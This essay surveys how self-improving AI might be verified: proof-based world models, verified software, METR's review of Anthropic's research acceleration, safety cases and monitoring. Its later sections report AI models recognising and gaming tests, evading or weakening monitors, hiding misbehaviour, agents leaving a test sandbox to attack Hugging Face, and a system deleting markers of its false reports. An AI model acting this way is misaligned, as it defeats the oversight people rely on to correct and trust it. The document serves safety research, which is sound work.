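The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through *Safeguarded AI*, a programme that Dalrymple founded. According to the programme's web page, one of its teams studies how AI could make the supply of medicines more resilient. A much simpler, invented example shows how the three parts fit together.

An AI system decides how much of a medicine a hospital should order. In the experts' world model, the wards use at most 12 doses a day and a delivery arrives within three days of the order. The specification requires that the hospital never run out.

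The AI proposes a rule of ordering enough every morning to bring the stock and the outstanding orders together to 48 doses. The certificate is a short argument that the stock cannot run out under this rule. On the morning three days ago, stock and outstanding orders came to 48 doses, and everything ordered by then has now arrived. From that morning to the end of today, the wards will have used at most four days' worth, or 4 × 12 = 48 doses.

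This argument covers every possible pattern of demand, of which there are more than 10³³ in 30 days. The verifier only has to check the argument and the multiplication. How the AI found the rule doesn't matter, even if the search took a huge neural network and years of data. If the AI had proposed 40 doses, the verifier would have rejected the rule, because four days of maximum demand with slow deliveries would leave the hospital eight doses short.

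Four such days in a row may be very unlikely, so the experts could add probabilities to the model. Suppose the wards need 12 doses on one day in ten, independently of other days, and at most 8 otherwise. With 40 doses, the hospital runs out only if the wards need 12 on at least three of the four days, which has a probability of about 0.37 per cent. Over 30 days the risk could reach 11 per cent, and the managers would have to decide whether to accept it.

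In an epidemic, days of high demand cluster, so the second calculation would understate the risk. The first proof would still be valid as long as demand never exceeded 12, because it used only the range of demand, not probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where the model assigns probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify assigning any.

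They also recommend a monitor that compares events with the world model. If a delivery took four days, the hospital would know that the model was wrong and could turn to an emergency supplier. As in the Simplex architecture for aircraft, the backup must itself be safe. Operators can also approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before renewing the approval, so there is less to prove each time.

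### Checking a system stronger than its checker

The checker can be far less capable than the system that finds the proof, as with certificates for self-modifications. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write one in a few hundred lines of code. But people would have to understand the world model and the specification as well as the checker.

This approach has an advantage for a self-improving system because the guarantee does not depend on how the system was produced. The hospital's verifier would treat an ordering rule from the fiftieth version the same way as one from the first. But the successor must be unable to alter the checker, the world model or the specification. A more capable successor may also find kinds of action the world model does not describe. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all of the system's future effects that are relevant to safety, so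 engineers may have to extend it whenever the system gains an ability.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues against relying on tests mainly because testers may be less capable than the system or the people attacking it. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. A proof that covers every input rules out such behaviour, provided that the world model includes everything the system could do.

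Somebody still has to write the world model in a form people can read. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that this may be easier than making the AI readable, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. They acknowledge that this may vary by field.

### When the world model is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the probability of serious harm is at most one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important. In that case the proof gives no information, and harm could be certain. The best bound on the total risk is

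0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent. A proof a thousand times stronger would leave this figure almost unchanged, whereas halving the chance of a faulty model would halve it. The real risk may be much lower, because a faulty model need not lead to harm, but the proof cannot show that it is.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for world models that may err at any step. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The guarantee therefore weakens over time, as it does over repeated self-modifications.

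Both calculations need a figure for the chance that the model is wrong, which a proof does not provide. The hospital's engineers could estimate it from past records. If the wards never used more than 12 doses on any of the last 1,000 days, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that demand exceeds 12 on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of days, assuming that the days are independent and that the future resembles the past. Even then, demand could exceed 12 on about one day a year. To support a figure of one in a million, they would need records of about three million such days, or more than 8,000 years.

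They could instead make the model more conservative. An upper limit of 20 doses a day is more likely to be true than a limit of 12, but the hospital would have to keep 80 doses in stock or on order. The drawback of a safer assumption is easy to see here, but in a model with thousands of assumptions, experts would first have to find the doubtful ones.

Many learned world models are confidently wrong in new situations. In principle, a learner can avoid this by keeping many candidate theories and weighting each by how well it fits the data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation is usually infeasible, but hope that neural networks can approximate it, and that the approximation will improve with more computing power. More computing power would not help if none of the candidate theories described the situation that mattered.

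### Modelling the physical and social world

Critics doubt that adequate world models are possible. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a prover could derive the effects of an AI system's actions. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a more uncertain model yields a weaker guarantee. This answers the charge of false precision, but the guarantee might be too weak to justify using the system. They also argue that an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans would need an accurate model of the world, so building one must be possible. However, the verifier's model has to cover every plan the AI might choose, while an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works. Finally, they argue that every safety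 method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write one even if the guarantee is weak.

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objects that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits. They see a greater difficulty in facts that physics alone does not supply, such as whether a molecule is toxic, which depends on what human cells are like.

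The gap looks widest in biology. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and must keep the risk of harmful uses below a set limit. This requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such modelling as needing "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a much narrower goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the verifier needs hardly any model of biology, but the proof does not cover pathogens missing from the list.

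For human behaviour, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests listing everything a person might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case. This avoids having to predict people, but it can make the specification impossible to meet. If a pedestrian may step out one metre in front of a moving car, no car can guarantee that it will never hit anyone. The designers could assume that pedestrians stay on the pavement when a car is that close, but the proof would then not cover accidents in which someone does step out, which are the ones that worry people.

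### Defining harm

Harm is also difficult to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, and people disagree about borderline cases. The designers could require only that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

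Designers can sometimes specify the whole system's behaviour without defining what each part should do. For example, they can require that a car avoid collisions without formally defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. This works because a collision is a physical event. A chatbot's effects on its users are harder to put in physical terms.

Designers could use a measurable substitute for harm, but a capable system may find ways to improve its score on the measure without reducing the harm. If the hospital's AI also advised doctors, it could prevent shortages by persuading them to prescribe less. To rule this out, the specification would need a clause about patients' health, and the world model would need to describe how doctors respond to advice.

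AI could help people choose between specifications by finding cases where two candidates give different results. Suppose one version counts every missing dose as a shortage, and another counts it only if no substitute is available. The managers would have to decide which version they mean when shown a case in which a patient receives a substitute. This can improve a specification, although people can judge only the cases they see.

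Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of formal objective, so the problem isn't unique to theirs. But developers who test a chatbot can ask people to judge its answers one at a time, whereas a proof requires a definition in advance that covers every answer.

### What happened to verified software

Software is the most favourable case for this approach, because the rules of a programming language determine most of what a program does. Even there, proof has taken a lot of work. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, reports in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that verifying the seL4 kernel's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or one person-year for every 340 lines. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

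From 2012 to 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, which built verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter. Expert attackers could not break it. They were looking for anything the engineers had overlooked, so their failure is evidence that the assumptions behind the proofs were sound, as well as the proofs themselves.

Other verified systems have failed. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found bugs in three verified distributed systems, programs that run across several computers. Most of the bugs were in the assumptions, the specifications or the tools. For instance, a proof that a database never loses a record might assume that the disk stores data in the order the program sends it. If the disk changes the order and the power fails, the database may lose the record even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues add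 that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose verifying the hardware too, starting with simple sensors and memory chips that reveal any tampering.

These failures show where faults remain after engineers have verified the code, not that proof is useless. A world model for a general AI system would contain far more assumptions than a model of a disk.

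### AI that writes its own proofs

AI has begun to make proofs easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", which generates code that may contain bugs from a description in ordinary language. The benchmark uses three programming languages that support such proofs.

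| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The sets contain different numbers of problems, so the languages cannot be compared exactly by these rates. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference. On verification alone in Dafny, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year, and the models available in late 2026 are considerably stronger than those tested. A low success rate also matters less than it would for ordinary code, because the checker rejects a failed proof and the developer can let the model try again.

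By 2026 the method had reached widely used software. Ammann reports that a team at the Lean FRO, which develops the Lean language, used a general-purpose AI system to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

This is a valuable theorem about a real program, but a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it too, without compressing anything. The theorem also covers only files that the library itself has compressed. An attacker can send a file that no compressor produced, and a different theorem would be needed to cover that case. Similarly, an AI system could meet the reasonable-looking specification "the output is in order" by writing a sorting program that always returns an empty list. A human programmer would probably not write such a program, because people know what sorting is for,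 but an automated search for anything that passes the checker could easily find it.

Specifications therefore matter more as proofs become easier to produce. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. ARIA is funding tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Researchers have also started to measure how well AI can write specifications. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of 189 programming problems in Lean, treats the code, the specification and the proof as separate tasks. If the same model writes both the specification and the code, both may contain the same mistake about the program's purpose, and the proof will still pass.

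### The course of the Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's programme began in mid-2024 with £59 million. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, which was broader than making proofs cheaper. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's proposals before anyone carries them out.

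ARIA funded 22 theory projects to develop languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Another nine teams worked on applications, as the University of Oxford announced in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also set aside £18 million for an organisation to develop the machine learning.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools. It later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems, which would have been the programme's most direct test of guarantees outside software. ARIA said that rapid advances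 in AI had undermined a founding assumption of the programme, that high-risk systems might not become openly available.

In her revised thesis, Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She points out that AI models have found thousands of security holes, including one that had remained for 27 years in a carefully audited operating system. Attackers can use the same models, so she wants to use proofs to eliminate whole classes of holes.

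ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA requires teams to work in eight-week cycles and a separate team to attack each verified system. The attacks test the assumptions behind the proofs, which a proof checker cannot do. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The medicine-supply team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. ARIA says the team is still building and testing its products with industrial partners. This groundwork is useful, but it does not yet show that a verified AI system can manage a real supply chain.

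The change of course partly supports the critics. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes AI that develops verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety, and argues that using such tools instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues had responded to the competition argument by saying that specifications and verification methods are reusable, so each new system would take less work to verify. ARIA's experience suggests that reducing this work may not be enough. AI did make proofs easier to produce, but developers released powerful systems without waiting for a gatekeeper.

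### A bounded machine for each task

Yoav Hollander, who led the creation of three standards for verification and validation, proposes a method that depends less on proof (Hollander, 2025). People would ask an early AGI to design a limited machine, such as a self-driving car or a system for finding a cure for cancer, instead of doing the machine's task itself. The AGI would also have to verify the machine thoroughly. The machine would not be allowed to improve itself freely, and every new version would have to go through the whole process again. People would audit the evidence and could veto the machine's use.

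Most of that evidence comes from simulated scenarios, with measures of how many kinds of situation the tests have covered. Suppose the testers of a car list 10 road layouts, 6 kinds of weather and 20 manoeuvres by other drivers, or 1,200 combinations. If the simulator has run 1,140 of them, coverage is 95 per cent, and the testers know which 60 are missing. The figure does not account for anything they left off the list, such as a horse on the road.

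Simulation can handle situations that are too complicated for a proof, and industries such as car-making already use it. It provides a weaker guarantee, because a car may fail in a variation that nobody simulated. The simulator is also a world model, so engineers have to compare it with real roads. If it makes wet surfaces less slippery than they are, all 1,200 combinations could give misleading results.

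If developers put every version through the whole process again, they don't need to show that an update preserves safety, because they don't rely on results from the previous version. However, they must do a full round of testing each time. As with the medical software, repeated attempts also give a bad version more chances to pass.

The process covers the machine but not the AGI that designs it. Hollander acknowledges that his method relies on the AGI's obedience and on incentives that deter AI systems from colluding. An AGI that meant to deceive people could put a flaw in the machine and omit the test scenario that would expose it. Human auditors would then have to notice the omission. Hollander also expects only partial assurance when competition leaves little time, and he offers the method as a complement to other safety work.

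## How AI laboratories check models that help build the next ones

AI laboratories use their current models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next ones. The self-improving system is the whole company, where people still direct the research. Nobody has written a formal specification for a general language model, so developers check each new model with tests, surveys and expert judgement, and sometimes invite outsiders to review their conclusions.

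METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes one of the closest outside looks at an AI laboratory. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models and their risks, wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its Claude models faster than before, and how much AI had contributed. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before tests for them exist.

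### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff surveys, amounts of code written and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

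METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the removed evidence. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Full publication would not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR's own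 team disagreed about it.

### How fast the models are improving

Anthropic measures progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. The index gets round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a standard version, a model with capability C is expected to score

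1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If a = 0.1 and D = 150, a model with capability 150 scores 50 per cent and one with capability 170 scores 88 per cent. On a harder benchmark, with D = 170, the same two models score 12 and 50 per cent. Models that have taken both tests link the two, so analysts can place a new model on the scale even if it has never taken the old test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

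Analysts look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. METR estimates the same ratio for Anthropic, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This implies that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in about two.

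The interval does not cover all of the uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, or because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration would be an artefact. In the example above, if scores had really risen by 13.6 points a year before October 2025, the ratio would be only 1.4.

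Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They had expected no marked acceleration, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute, so their conclusion at least did not confirm what they already believed.

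The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check. In a March 2026 test summarised in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed the checks in SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the capability index could similarly exaggerate progress, though METR also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated real-world effects.

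### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why Anthropic's models began to improve faster. It guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

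Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

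Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for a person's work and five waiting for training runs to finish. If the person works 12 times as fast, the project still takes about 5.4 days, so it is 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up only the person's work can never make the project more than twice as fast.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already criticized an earlier survey, in which employees claimed a fourfold gain in productivity, because outsiders could not tell what question the employees had answered or how long they had spent on it.

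Records of code look more objective. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as before AI, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. None of these measures could establish a doubling on its own, and METR claims only that the interviews and surveys are consistent with one.

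### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and its risk reports discuss the danger from automating that research. In a May 2026 review, METR found that the discussion in the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said that Anthropic had relied on a survey with weaknesses in its sample size and framing, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating it fully.

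Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its next risk report, published in August, that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. It had become less confident of this judgement because its most concrete tests were "saturating" (Benzinga, 2026), meaning that they no longer registered gains in ability. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

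METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers of the public version could learn that the factor was below 2, but not how close it was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read the full assessment and Anthropic's policy, wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration also seemed to have been crossed.

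Anthropic's August statement compares the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's figure of 1.9 compares recent progress with earlier progress, and part of that difference has other causes. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the additional 0.9, or 0.72, then progress without it would have been 1.18 times the earlier rate. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives a factor of about 1.6 for AI's contribution. The real factor is probably higher, since researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, but nobody has measured how much. METR's numbers therefore don't establish whether AI has doubled the speed of research.

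Anthropic's threshold leaves room for interpretation, whereas a formal requirement would specify which comparison to use and how to measure it. Anthropic is also the first to interpret the threshold. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands in relation to its policy.

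### New models during the assessment

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in 2026, codenamed Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August or September) and Model 4 (September or October). Two of the three therefore finished training during METR's 11 weeks or very close to them.

Estimates of acceleration rose as newer models entered the data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR arrived at 1.9 because it could include unreleased Anthropic models. An outsider looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had barely changed.

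METR published its judgement about the models of 15 July on 5 November, 16 weeks later. It was useful as an audit but came too late to hold back the next models, since Anthropic had already finished training at least two more. Such delays matter more when progress is faster. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, an 11-week assessment spans as much progress as 21 weeks did before. Approving changes in advance, as regulators do for medical software, does not solve this when nobody can list the changes.

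### What a release assessment checks

Before releasing a model, the developer runs its own assessment and publishes it as a *system card*. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 combines tests of capability thresholds, behavioural tests of alignment and a judgement of overall risk. METR also evaluated the model independently before its release, according to METR's *Updates*.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that would call for stronger precautions, for example in helping someone to make a weapon. Testing for it comes closest to verification, because the testers compare a measurement with a limit they set beforehand. If a model fails tasks that anything above the threshold could do, that is good evidence that it is below. But a model that passes every task may still be below the threshold, because the tasks may be too easy. Saturated tests made Anthropic less sure of itself in August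 for this reason.

Behavioural tests examine whether a model does what people want when it could do something else. Testers might give it a goal and access to a company's files, then see whether it deceives anyone or exceeds its instructions. Comparing the record of what it did with a written list of misconduct resembles verification. Deciding what belongs on the list, and whether the situations are realistic, is closer to validation.

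Claude models do part of the grading. In Petri, for example, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, one model plays the users and software that the tested model deals with, and another reads the conversations and scores them. This makes it possible to score far more conversations than people could read. Anthropic has also used its own models to estimate how much of its research Claude leads, and the estimate for August 2026 was 26 per cent.

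The risk judgement is the part that most resembles validation. Employees of the company that wants to sell the model weigh the test results, the safeguards and the likely uses, and decide whether to release it. External review can help, but its value depends on what the reviewers see and may publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

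### Safety cases

A safety case explains how a model's test results together give a reason to trust it. It starts from a claim such as "this system is safe enough for this use", breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. A system card can contain hundreds of results without this explanation.

METR's researchers took a similar approach in September 2026 to a monitor that reviews an AI agent's actions one at a time and blocks dangerous ones. They listed the claims that would have to hold for the monitor to work, the evidence for each claim, and the gaps that remained. A simple version might have four claims:

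- The monitor receives every action before it takes effect.
- It recognises the dangerous ones.
- It can block them in time.
- The agent cannot switch it off or alter what it receives.

The case fails if any of its four claims is false. If reviewers give each claim a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80 per cent. More evidence for the second claim, say from thousands of extra tests, would not reduce doubts about the other three. Setting the argument out lets reviewers find the weakest claim and challenge it.

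On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that frontier training runs continue only with a safety case. The timing of the safety case is the most important part of the proposal, because most assessments happen just before release, when the developer may already have been using the model internally for months. METR warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release. A model that helps build its successor can pass on a fault even if it is never released.

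A safety case during training has to cover a model that is still changing. Suppose the developer pauses training halfway and finds that the model cannot break out of its test environment. That result applies only to the model at that point. To resume training, the developer must also argue that the model will not gain this ability before the next pause, which requires a forecast of its progress. Frequent pauses make the forecast easier but slow the training down.

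Other industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. An RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work largely as paperwork. An AI developer that has spent heavily on a training run has a strong reason to assume that its model is safe.

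Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan argued in March 2026 that the safety cases proposed by AI alignment researchers have significant limitations, and that these researchers should learn more from established safety engineering. Aviation engineers can draw on known designs and long records of failures, but a new language model has no comparable record, and nobody can trace most of its behaviour to identifiable parts. Methods from safety engineering would expose gaps in a safety case but would not supply the missing evidence.

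### A release that OpenAI stopped

Internal tests have stopped at least one major release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's tests.

This rejection is good evidence that OpenAI's checks can stop a valuable product. The model failed a requirement about its conduct, which is harder to test than its ability. But OpenAI set the requirement, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders cannot tell how badly the model failed or whether earlier models would have passed the same tests. One rejection also does not show how many faulty models the checks let through.

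A laboratory can withhold a model from the public and still use it in research. Anthropic's employees gave their highest productivity ratings to a model that the company had not released. For self-improvement, the decision to allow internal use matters more than the decision to release a model publicly, but system cards are usually written for the public release.

### When models recognise a test

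All these assessments assume that a model will behave in use as it did in the tests. That assumption is safe for an ACAS Xu network, which has no way of representing whether the intruder aircraft is real. But a language model can often tell that it is being tested from clues such as an implausible company name or a password left where it is easy to find.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied the effect in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

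A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases when it believes the situation is real, and in 0.5 per cent when it believes it is in a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of

0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.75%.

A later version with the same tendencies recognises nine tests in ten, so its measured rate of misbehaviour drops to 0.95 per cent. The developer would see misbehaviour fall by almost two-thirds, although the rate in real use stayed at 5 per cent. Better scores therefore don't show whether behaviour has improved unless the testers also know how often the model recognised the test.

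Models appear to be getting better at recognising tests. In November 2026, METR summarised a study in which AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models had become better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task was an obvious temptation to misbehave. This kind of recognition is especially troublesome because a model could behave well whenever testers were examining its conduct and still show its full ability elsewhere. The study shows that models can make the distinction, but not that they exploit it.

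Testers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but this works only if the model writes down what affects its behaviour. METR found in April 2026 that a little extra training made models better at controlling what appeared in their reasoning when instructed to. Across four models, the average success rate on new tasks rose from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent. The rate is still low, so reading the reasoning remains useful, but developers could accidentally make it less reliable through further training.

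In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking ability left the intended test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluation of a capable agent therefore needs containment, and someone needs to check the assumptions behind that containment.

Testers could reduce the problem by drawing their tests from real work and by monitoring models after release. The monitoring systems also need testing. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks on OpenAI's system and had also found vulnerabilities.

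### AI that checks AI

Laboratories increasingly also use AI to check and repair models, since people cannot read everything that thousands of agents produce. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, AI systems that look for ways to correct faults in a model's behaviour. The systems mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted.

Ten successes out of ten is encouraging, but the sample is small. A system that could mitigate only 74 per cent of such failures would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Success on other kinds of failure is more uncertain. The researchers already knew about each of the ten, so they could measure whether it had become rarer. Nobody can assign an automated researcher to remove a fault that nobody has noticed. A repair may also improve the measurement without removing the fault, as when the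 Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that revealed its false reports.

AI graders can also miss misconduct that human spot checks are unlikely to catch. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 test conversations contain serious misconduct, and an AI grader flags 9 of them along with 1 per cent of the harmless conversations. People then need to read only the roughly 109 flagged conversations instead of all 10,000, but one serious case remains among the 9,890 or so left unread. Reading 500 of those at random would give only about a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

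A grader that makes the same errors as the tested model could do much worse. For example, if both classify a certain kind of deception as normal politeness, the grader could miss all ten cases, and so could a second grader of the same kind.

Models may also deliberately evade monitoring. In August 2025, METR's experiments found that models from three leading developers all struggled to evade AI monitors. Two months later, METR reported that small models could learn to evade larger ones, though harder tasks were easier to detect, so using a larger model as the monitor does not guarantee detection. METR has also warned that AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommends protecting the tools that record their actions as carefully as any other critical security system.

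Outside reviewers also depend on AI. When METR assessed what Anthropic's models contribute, it used its free access to those same models mainly for data analysis. Kwa states that Claude checked the mathematics behind his estimate and that no second person did. Nothing suggests that this distorted either result, and errors in a calculation are easy to expose. A subtle bias in a model's summary of 15 interviews would be much harder to find.

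Reviewers can test a checker by planting faults in the work it checks. If it finds 48 out of 50, they can estimate that it misses about 4% of faults of those kinds. They can also compare the findings of models from different developers, and have people repeat a random sample of the work from the original data. These measures take time, which is scarce when a laboratory finishes a new model every month or two. People must still decide which faults to plant and which disagreements between checkers matter.
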